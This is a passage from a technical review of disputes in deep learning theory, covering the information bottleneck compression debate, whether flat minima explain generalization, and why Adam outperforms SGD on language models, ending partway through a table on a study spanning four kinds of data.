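The ReLU unit turns the four negative inputs into zero and keeps the positive ones distinct, so it carries exactly 2 bits at every weight. With fixed bins that cover the range up to 16, the unit's largest output, the estimated information instead rises steadily from zero as the weight grows. Fixed bins could also hide real compression. If the four positive outputs merged into one value while the weight was 0.3, the true information would fall from 2 bits to 1, but the binned estimate would be zero before and after.

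Researchers bin the outputs because the exact mutual information is useless for most networks. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so H(T|X) is zero for discrete values and I(X;T) equals H(T). If tanh units receive inputs that vary continuously, their exact outputs can encode unlimited detail, and the mutual information is infinite. With a finite set of N equally likely inputs, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own pattern of outputs, so the mutual information stays at its maximum, log₂ N. For the 4,096 inputs in the original experiment, that is 12 bits throughout training. Computers round numbers, but when Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the machine's own precision, most layers still stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest, highest tanh layers compressed, near the end of training.

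### Competing estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public forum while the conference paper was under review. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), they wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators. One treats each output as if it had a little random noise, and the other uses the distances between neighboring outputs. With both, they still found no compression in ReLU networks. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues tried another estimator on a ReLU example from the dispute and found both phases.

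Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to using a single set of bins for the whole network. In a ReLU network, the largest values in different layers, or at different times in training, can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a single set of bins can put nearly all of one layer's values into the lowest bin. They chose new bins for each layer at each stage of training, so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed, some only fitted and some did neither, depending on their initial weights. The average over 50 networks showed no clear phases. Adding a penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly.

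These results support the complaint that the critics' bins could miss compression, but they don't reproduce the regular sequence of phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen in run after run. Fixed bins register compression when a layer's values shrink toward each other or form tight clusters, whereas bins that rescale with the layer mostly ignore shrinking, so adaptive bins aren't simply more accurate. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that choosing the bins, or the amount of imaginary noise, is separate from estimating the information well once that choice is made. A better estimator can't determine which bins or how much noise to use, because neither is part of the network.

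### Networks in which the information is finite

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) instead changed the network so that the exact mutual information would be finite and could change during training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, they added a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and measurement. The noise limits how finely a layer can encode its input, so the mutual information depends on what the network has learned (*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, 2020). Small amounts of noise barely affected performance. A network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation images with or without the noise.

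In a noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input rose and then fell. It fell when the layer's responses to inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters, because the noise made responses within a cluster hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues also showed that binned estimates track this clustering, including in networks without noise. The original experiment had therefore detected a real change during training, but that change was clustering rather than a change in mutual information.

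Tanh units produce clusters when they saturate, meaning that their outputs crowd near −1 and 1. When Goldfeld and colleagues limited saturation by constraining the weights, the compression almost vanished. But a noisy network with purely linear units also compressed, so saturation is not the only cause of clustering. This limits the critics' explanation, which attributed compression mainly to saturating units.

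Lorenzen and colleagues made the information finite by quantizing the network. Each unit's output could take only 2⁸ = 256 values, and the network used these rounded values in its own calculations during training. Binning, by contrast, rounds a copy of the outputs for analysis while the network goes on using the precise ones. On the original task, they could compute the mutual information exactly from all 4,096 inputs. They trained 50 networks of each kind and reached a split verdict:

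| Layer | Tanh networks | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Fitted, then compressed | Fitted, then compressed |
| Last hidden layer | Compressed | No compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Information stayed almost constant | Little or no compression |

Binning alone therefore explains neither the lack of compression that critics found in ReLU networks nor the compression originally found in the last hidden tanh layer. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the original results were not artifacts, but their evidence supports this only for the last two layers, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that all the hidden layers eventually compress.

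Quantization changes the network, so applying the verdict to ordinary networks requires another auxiliary assumption. Networks with 16 possible values per unit gave results closer to the binned ones, but they also fitted the data less well. This suggests that ordinary networks use fine distinctions that coarse bins discard. The ReLU result also has exceptions. When Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with a two-unit bottleneck layer on handwritten digits, some hidden layers compressed slightly. That network reached only about 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent, and their information stayed at the maximum in every layer except the last.

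Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, limited each hidden unit to two possible values and trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of experiments, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25 percent below its peak. In the plotted examples, however, the peak came on the first pass through the data, so these networks did not follow the original sequence, in which information about the input first rises and then falls.

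They also criticized the 8-bit study because a layer of eight units with 256 values each has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and no dataset is large enough to estimate their probabilities. An estimate from N examples then tends to be close to log₂ N, whatever the true value is. This objection is fair for the measurements on handwritten digits but much weaker for the 12-digit task, where Lorenzen and colleagues used every possible input and did not need to estimate anything from a sample.

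### Compression and generalization

To test whether compression explains generalization, Saxe and colleagues trained deep linear networks on data generated by a simpler linear network. They could calculate both the generalization error and, after assuming a fixed amount of noise, the mutual information in these networks. Of two networks that did not compress, one generalized well and the other overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30 percent of the original data compressed but still overfitted. By these measures, compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

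They also gave an example that needs no training. If a linear network has two weights in a row, dividing the first by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, so it generalizes exactly as before. But its hidden signal is now ten times smaller, so the noise assumed for the measurement hides more of it and the measured information falls. Since the measured information can change while every prediction stays the same, it can't by itself determine how well a network generalizes.

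The noisy networks gave a similar result. The network whose constrained weights prevented compression reached 98 percent test accuracy, while the one that compressed reached 97 percent. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had also found that when they trained on only 5 percent of the inputs, the compression phase removed information about the label as well, which they thought looked very much like overfitting. So even in their own account, compression helps only when there is enough data.

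One defense of the theory is that only the loss of irrelevant information matters. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's total information about the input did not fall. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. This result is compatible with a version of the theory that has no separate compression phase, but the usual information plane would not show the loss of irrelevant information.

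For the binary networks, Nothnagel and Geiger made 19 comparisons between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy. More compressed layers went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 comparisons and higher accuracy in four, and there was no significant relationship in the other three. The networks differed in weight decay, which can remove useful as well as irrelevant information if it is too strong, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of compression. They do show that a compressed layer is not a reliable sign that a network generalizes well.

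Chelombiev and colleagues found a positive correlation with generalization only for compression in the output layer. One reason to expect this correlation is that a network produces fewer distinct output patterns as it becomes confident in its answers, which lowers the measured information in that layer (Geiger, 2020, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*).

### Sampling noise and compression

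The claim about noise was the easiest to test fairly. Saxe and colleagues compared tanh networks trained with full batches to tanh networks trained by SGD. Both groups had the same activation function and bins, so any distortion from the bins should have affected them in much the same way. The two groups compressed to a similar degree. ReLU networks did not compress under either training method.

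Sampling noise is therefore not necessary for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured. It could still have caused the compression in their runs if some other cause had replaced it in full-batch training, but nothing suggests that this happened. Growing weights saturate tanh units under both SGD and full-batch training, which accounts for the compression in both cases. The change in the gradients that was supposed to start the compression also occurred in networks that never compressed. Noise may still affect how much a layer compresses, since Geiger cites a study in which SGD compressed the output layer more than another optimizer did. Whether noise helps networks generalize in some other way is a separate question.

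Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. Random wandering could make the final weights highly unpredictable from one run to the next. But the theory requires that, in a single trained network, a layer's values leave a lot of uncertainty about the input, and unpredictable weights don't generally imply this.

### Why the dispute lasted

Geiger surveyed 20 sets of experiments on the information plane. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. He argued that results from different estimators only appear to conflict, because their graphs plot different quantities under the same axis labels. Defenders of the theory could blame bad measurement for any missing compression, and critics could blame it for any observed compression. The true value for the original tanh network was a constant 12 bits, so the 30-bin estimate was wrong from the start, and a better estimate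 of the same quantity could not help. Researchers could make progress on the dispute only once they asked what the bins were measuring, or built networks in which the quantity could change.

Saxe and colleagues and Lorenzen and colleagues both reproduced the original observation with tanh units and 30 bins. The experiments also showed that it does not hold in general, most clearly in the quantized ReLU networks, where measurement error could not explain the missing compression. In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which Tishby supervised, Shwartz-Ziv still maintained that SGD works by fitting and then compressing, though he called estimating mutual information one of the hardest problems in applying the theory. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teaches the information plane along with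 the objections, including that compression is not universal and that binned estimates can track clustering.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) avoided mutual information altogether in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured how accurately a simple decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from that layer's output. They studied nine large image networks after training, so their results don't bear on the two phases. In seven of the networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variation in the first layer's input but only 10 to 40 percent in the last layer's. They then measured layers of the same shape with random weights, to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. The difference between trained and random layers varied by architecture, so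 a fall in recoverability with depth is not by itself evidence that the network learned to discard information.

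## Mathematical counterexamples and surveys of trained networks

The claim that flat minima generalize better has a problem like the one Saxe and colleagues found with compression. Researchers can change a minimum's measured flatness without changing any of the network's predictions. They have also tested the claim in two ways that were mostly missing from the earlier disputes. Some have constructed counterexamples by hand, and others have trained thousands of networks to see whether those at flatter minima generalize better.

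### What flatness means

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. The slope there is zero, so the loss nearby depends mainly on the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. For a network with many weights, the curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) adds up the curvature in all directions. A minimum is sharp if these numbers are large and flat if they are small.

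*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) argued that flat minima correspond to simple networks. If the loss barely changes when the weights move, the network still works with each weight rounded to a few digits, whereas a sharp minimum needs more digits. Fewer digits give the network a shorter description, with less room to store the peculiarities of its training examples, so it should overfit less.

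### Large batches and sharp minima

The idea became popular again when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used it to explain why networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar, but test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

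"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. In a deep image network trained on CIFAR-10, the loss could rise by about 0.09 inside this box after small-batch training, but by about 9 after large-batch training. The paper concluded that large batches generalize worse because they lead to sharp minima, which the noise in small batches helps a network escape.

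*Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes a rival finding that the gap in test accuracy comes from making too few weight updates. One of Keskar and colleagues' own experiments also weakens the link between sharpness and test accuracy. When they randomly shifted, rotated and flipped the training images, the large-batch version of the same CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3 percent, slightly more than the small-batch version's 89.8. The large-batch network's loss could still rise by about 4.7 inside the box, while they report that the small-batch minima looked much as before. Large-batch sharpness had roughly halved, so sharpness may have played some part, but most of the sharpness gap remained even though the accuracy gap had closed.

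### Rescaling a network

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how to make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. Their method works because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

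The smallest example has two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example with input 1 and correct answer 1. The network outputs w₁w₂, and the loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. At these points, the Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 2, so its trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²). One eigenvalue is zero because the loss stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so the other equals the trace. The table compares two points on the curve.

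| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | about 200 |
| Highest loss if each weight moves by up to 0.1 | 0.044 | 1.04 |
| Highest loss if each weight moves by up to 10 percent | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The two networks make identical predictions, but one is 50 times sharper by the usual measure. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same rescaling can raise the largest curvature of any minimum with some curvature above any chosen number. In deeper networks, it can make many directions sharp at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region has a different problem. Rescaling extends that region without limit, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

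### What the counterexample refutes

The flatter of two minima does not always generalize better if we measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian or the largest curvature. Given one ReLU network that generalizes well and another that generalizes badly, we can rescale the weights of the good one, without changing its outputs, until it is the sharper of the two.

Rescaling is also an unusually clean intervention because it changes a trained network's sharpness without changing its accuracy on any dataset. So the raw sharpness of the final weights can't be what makes a network generalize. A causal claim about flatness has to be about either a property that rescaling doesn't change or how sharpness during training influences which function the network learns.

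But the counterexample doesn't show that training reaches the rescaled weights, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks that generalize well tend to be in flatter minima. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts with two similar weights ends near (1, 1) rather than (10, 0.1). Larger steps also rule out (10, 0.1), because sharpness can't stay above 2/η, which is only 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise in SGD usually keeps sharpness below even this limit. Sharpness could therefore be informative about the weights that ordinary training reaches, even though it is uninformative about arbitrary weights.

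This defense is weaker for networks with normalization layers, where doubling the weights before such a layer divides their raw curvature by four but leaves the output unchanged. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) proved that, when a network's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay can be matched exactly by one with an exponentially growing learning rate and a changing weight decay. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second become enormous. Few people would choose that schedule, but it is a way of training that changes any measure that depends on the size of the weights.

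The original proposal was more careful than many later versions. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight. The point (1, 1) meets this condition, with a curvature of 2 for both weights, whereas the curvatures at (10, 0.1) are 0.02 and 200.

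### Measures that rescaling doesn't change

The last row of the table suggests a way to repair the claim. If each weight may move only in proportion to its own size, both networks are equally sharp. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied a measure of this kind, adaptive sharpness, which other researchers had introduced in 2021. In its worst-case form, it is

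the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all changes with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|,

where ρ sets how large the changes may be. Multiplying a weight by 10 also multiplies its permitted change by 10. The rescaled network therefore has the same set of possible neighbors as the original, computing the same functions, and the maximum is the same.

Scaling up a classifier's final outputs can still lower its adaptive sharpness without changing the classes it predicts. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs make it more confident, which brings the usual classification loss closer to zero and makes it flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after normalizing the outputs.

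Dinh and colleagues also made a more general argument, which adaptive sharpness does not answer. The choice of coordinates for the weights is arbitrary. If a network's single weight θ is rewritten as g(η), the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by g′(η)², so a suitable g can make any minimum look flat. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) replies that this happens only if people don't convert distances along with the coordinates. This answers the argument about coordinates well, but someone still has to choose the original distances. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all weight settings related by rescaling, or by swapping hidden units, as a single point. It defines flatness on the resulting space and proves theorems linking this flatness to generalization.

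These repairs remove the known counterexamples based on rescaling, but they don't establish whether flatter networks generalize better. To find out, researchers began to compare large numbers of trained networks.

### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures that might predict generalization. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, because otherwise a measure could succeed just by detecting how well a network fitted its training data.

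They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, meaning the difference between training and test accuracy. Their score was Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0.4 means the measure orders about 70 percent of pairs correctly. A measure that only detects depth would score 0.362 across all their networks, so they also compared networks that differed in just one hyperparameter and averaged the scores over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores only 0.11 on this average. The table shows their results for two sharpness measures, the second of which adjusts for the size of each weight.

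| Hyperparameter varied | Ordinary sharpness | Size-adjusted sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 |
| Average of the seven | 0.398 | 0.516 |
| All pairs together | 0.400 | 0.484 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and one from a well-known theoretical bound scored −0.537, so it usually ranked networks backwards. But ordinary sharpness also got the direction wrong for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. More dropout generally narrowed the generalization gap even though it made the minima sharper.

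Jiang and colleagues knew that a correlation might not be causal. A higher learning rate could make a network flatter, and the flatness could then improve generalization, or the higher rate could cause both separately. Comparing networks that differ only in learning rate can't distinguish these possibilities. So Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still carried information about generalization once they knew the values of up to two hyperparameters. Size-adjusted sharpness did best on this test too. However, at least five other hyperparameters could still vary, and the test assumed that hyperparameters affect generalization only through some measurable property of the network. Sharpness could pass by being correlated with that property, without affecting generalization itself.

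### Failures that an average hides

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's results across different kinds of comparison. A measure that is always right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in a tenth has a high average score, but it can't be a general explanation of why networks generalize, because it reliably predicts the opposite of the effect that one change to training has.

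They repeated the exercise with 24 measures and judged each by its worst result. Each comparison involved two settings that differed in one hyperparameter, with ten runs of each, and they discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise. Across 1.6 million rankings, every measure had at least one comparison that it got wrong every time. One flatness measure worked well when they increased the depth from three layers to four but failed completely when they increased it from four to five. The noise filter mattered because only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between narrower and wider networks showed a clear difference in generalization.

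Judging a theory by its worst result is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues agree that useful theories have a limited scope. They use the failures to find that scope. For example, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and the flatness measure's failures with depth came almost entirely from CIFAR-10. A single consistent failure refutes the claim that flatter networks generalize better whatever else changes, but not a claim about one dataset or one hyperparameter. A researcher who narrows the claim after seeing these results needs new networks to test it on.

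They also use a simple linear classifier, the support vector machine, to show that a measure can predict well without being a cause. Training selects the smallest weights that separate two classes by a set margin. Small weights therefore indicate that the classes are far apart, which makes errors less likely. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training does not change any classification. The size of the weights reflects the data and the training method but does not itself affect accuracy.

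### Sharpness and the learning rate

Jiang and colleagues studied only convolutional networks on two datasets of small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied larger and more modern networks, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling could not explain a poor result. They checked whether sharpness correlated strongly with generalization or, failing that, whether the flattest networks tended to generalize well.

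| Networks | What differed between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet | Image alterations, weight decay, dropout, final learning rate | Flatter networks did no better, or did worse |
| 72 ImageNet classifiers based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions | Mainly learning rate, training length and regularization | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual images |
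| 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another | Random seed only | Correlations of at most 0.04 |
| 200 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, image alterations, strength of a method that seeks flat minima | Strong correlation within groups that shared the same image alterations, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the measure |

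The correlation in the ImageNet networks may have been poor because they had not fitted their training data completely and so were not at a minimum. The last experiment tested this by including only networks with at most 1 percent training error, and the overall correlation was still poor. In 200 transformers trained the same way, there was no strong positive correlation even within groups.

Adaptive sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at higher rates had flatter minima, especially within groups that used the same image alterations. Little besides the learning rate varied within those groups, which may be why sharpness predicted generalization there for residual networks. Higher rates also went with flatter minima in the CLIP networks, but those networks made more errors on unusual images, probably because large updates damage useful features that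 CLIP had already learned. If flatness itself improved generalization, the flatter CLIP networks should have done better. The correlation's change in direction makes sense if the learning rate affects flatness and generalization separately, because high rates can then harm generalization even as they lead to flatter minima.

Flatness could still have a small benefit that the damage to CLIP's features outweighs. The BERT experiment is useful here because all 50 networks had the same learning rate. Their error rates on one set of difficult test sentences ranged from 45 to 95 percent, and sharpness predicted almost none of this variation. This fits the common-cause explanation, although the result comes from one model and one task.

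Other measures also depend on the training method. Zhang and Louis studied the path norm, which sums up the strength of all the routes from a network's inputs to its outputs and is unaffected by rescaling layers. In a 50-layer network trained on small sets of clothing images, lowering the Adam optimizer's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to 100,000 or more, while test error hardly changed. A measure that avoids Dinh and colleagues' counterexample can therefore still mainly reflect the training method.

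Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any single sharpness measure will work everywhere. They analyzed a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The right measure depends on the data, because a small sum is a good sign for generalization if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is a better sign if all inputs matter about equally. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should interpret sharpness in relation to the complexity of the learned function, instead of always preferring flatter minima.

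### Flat solutions that generalize badly

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalize well, so flatness is not necessary for generalization. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) points out that their argument leaves open whether flatness is sufficient, and gives a counterexample to sufficiency using logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. A network can fit all its training labels, including wrong ones, and then become ever more confident in its predictions. As its confidence grows, the loss approaches zero and the loss surface around the solution becomes arbitrarily flat, while the network badly overfits. Earlier work on the same kind of network had found that, with squared loss, any solution fitting noisy data exactly must be sharp. Whether flatness protects against overfitting therefore depends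 partly on the loss function.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for a smooth convex problem, where the loss surface is a single bowl. For at least half of possible training sets, the loss has both a flat minimum that generalizes poorly and a sharp one that generalizes as well as possible. Here the two minima correspond to different predictions, so redefining flatness to ignore rescaling would not by itself remove the counterexample.

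Researchers have also tried to change sharpness directly. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization looks for nearby weights with a high loss and adjusts the network to lower the loss there. It often improves test accuracy, which is better evidence for a causal role than a correlation. But the method changes the whole course of training, so it may help by some route other than flatness. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes cases where it must, using two-layer ReLU networks. The paper proves that in some settings the flattest networks generalize. In others, some of the flattest networks don't generalize, and the algorithms that seek flatness fail too. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks again don't generalize, yet the algorithms still find ones that do, so flatness can't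 explain their success.

Ordinary gradient descent also seems to avoid some bad flat solutions. In the experiments with logistic loss, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the overfitted solutions from the counterexample, especially when there were many training examples. A claim limited to the minima that gradient descent reaches could therefore still be true, but its proponents would need to explain why gradient descent avoids the others.

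## Varying data, architecture and batch size together

The surveys of trained networks showed that flatness predicts generalization in some settings but not in others. Researchers can also vary several suspected causes together in a survey to find out whether those causes depend on one another. They have done this in the dispute over why Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, trains transformers to a lower loss than SGD does.

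### SGD with momentum and Adam

SGD with momentum replaces the current batch's gradient with a running average of recent gradients. If gₜ is the batch gradient at step t, the two steps are

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ.

With momentum β, the average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 10 steps at the common default of 0.9 and 50 at 0.98. In this dispute, "SGD" usually means SGD with momentum.

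Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ² and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ/(√vₜ + ε).

Here mₜ is the same average as before, with momentum now written β₁, and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, Adam uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by exactly η, a rule called sign descent.

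SGD and Adam often get similar results on convolutional image networks, but Adam usually does much better on transformers trained on text. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 130 million weights using large batches. Even after they tuned both learning rates, SGD's final loss was over 60 percent higher than Adam's.

### Five explanations and their predictions

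| Explanation | Why SGD would fall behind | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise | Batches of text occasionally give a gradient far from the true one, and SGD takes a bad step | The gap shrinks as noise falls |
| Rare words | A rare word adds little to the gradient, so SGD learns it slowly | Balancing the classes closes the gap, and adding rare classes to other data opens it |
| Unequal curvature | Parts of a transformer differ so much in curvature that no single learning rate suits them all | The gap appears wherever a network has such parts, at any batch size |
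| Softmax attention | The layers that weigh tokens against each other train unevenly | Replacing attention closes the gap |
| Batch size | Adam benefits from large batches and SGD does not | The gap shrinks with smaller batches |

The first and last explanations make opposite predictions, because small batches are noisier. The others could all be partly true.

### Removing the noise

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed the noise explanation in 2020, after finding that extreme gradient errors were more common in language models than in image models. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on two image tasks and three language tasks in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023). They increased the batch size in steps up to full-batch training and tuned the learning rate at every size. On the language tasks, the gap between SGD and Adam persisted or grew as the batch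 size increased.

As in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, removing the noise also cut the number of updates. Kunstner and colleagues therefore compared the optimizers after similar numbers of updates, and the gap still grew with batch size. This required stopping the small-batch runs after one pass through the data, so the comparison covers only early training. Even so, noise is clearly not necessary for the gap. It probably also contributes little at large batch sizes. If it contributed much, the gap should have narrowed as the noise fell, unless another cause grew at the same time.

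Sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam in full-batch training, but with small batches it could do worse than SGD. Much of Adam's advantage therefore seems to come from using only the signs of the gradients, which works best when there is little noise to flip them.

### Adding and removing rare classes

A language model picks the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so each token is a class. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, and rare words together make up a large share of the data. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues argued in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that this imbalance is what slows SGD down.

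They illustrated the argument with a model in which each class has its own weight wₖ and contributes ½πₖwₖ² to the loss, where πₖ is the class's frequency. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ, where η is the learning rate. If the most common class makes up a tenth of the data, a learning rate of 10 fits it in one step, and any rate above 20 makes it diverge. But at a rate of 10, the weight of a class with a frequency of 0.0001 shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step and takes about 690 steps to halve. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount per step.

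The main experiments added rare classes to data that had none. Copies of handwritten digit images were each given a small barcode in the corner, creating about 10,000 new classes with five images each. These classes made up half of the new dataset. On the original digits, gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. On the altered set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. An 18-layer residual network gave a similar result on photographs. SGD and Adam did about equally well when all classes were the same size, and Adam pulled ahead when class sizes followed the 1/k pattern. The network was the same in both cases, so its architecture can't explain the difference.

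Yadav, Xie and Li (2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplified a one-layer transformer in steps. They froze everything except the output layer, removed attention, gave every token the same representation, and finally removed the sampling noise. Sign descent stayed ahead of gradient descent throughout, and they proved that gradient descent learns rare words slowly in the simplest model. Unequal word frequencies can therefore produce a gap without attention or noise, but they don't always. The 2024 paper mentions imbalanced datasets that gradient descent fits quickly, because the examples have almost nothing in common and a network can learn each one independently. It also states that imbalance is probably not the only reason for Adam's lead.

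### Small batches

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for settings in which SGD trains language models well. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens and searched over learning rates and momentum values for both optimizers. The table shows the best perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

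| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

Every row used the same text and network, so rare words and unequal curvature are not enough to produce a large gap. At the largest batch size, SGD lagged most on rare tokens, as the rare-word explanation predicts, but this pattern disappeared at the smallest batch size.

Each run used the same amount of text, so a batch of 1,024 allowed only a sixteenth as many updates as a batch of 64. The gap shrank when Srećković and colleagues trained for more steps at a given batch size, so SGD with large batches keeps improving, but slowly.

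They explained this with a result about sign descent. The average SGD step is the same at every batch size, but the sign of a very noisy gradient is almost as likely to be wrong as right, so most sign-descent steps cancel out. If the noise in a single example is 100 times the true gradient, the average sign-descent step has less than 1 percent of its full length at a batch size of 1, about 8 percent at 100, and 68 percent at 10,000. Larger batches therefore help each sign-descent step make more progress on average, and Adam probably benefits in the same way.

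In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. The gap between optimizers grew with batch size, and even SGD without momentum was competitive when batches were small.

### Four kinds of data in one study

Each of these experiments varied one or two factors, mostly on text. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and another type of network on each of four kinds of data.

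| Data | Classes to predict | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 50,257 tokens, very unequal | GPT | Convolutional network |
| Photographs (ImageNet-21K) | 19,167 labels, very unequal | Vision transformer | ResNet50 |
| Human genome | 5 symbols, nearly equal | GPT | Network with linear attention |
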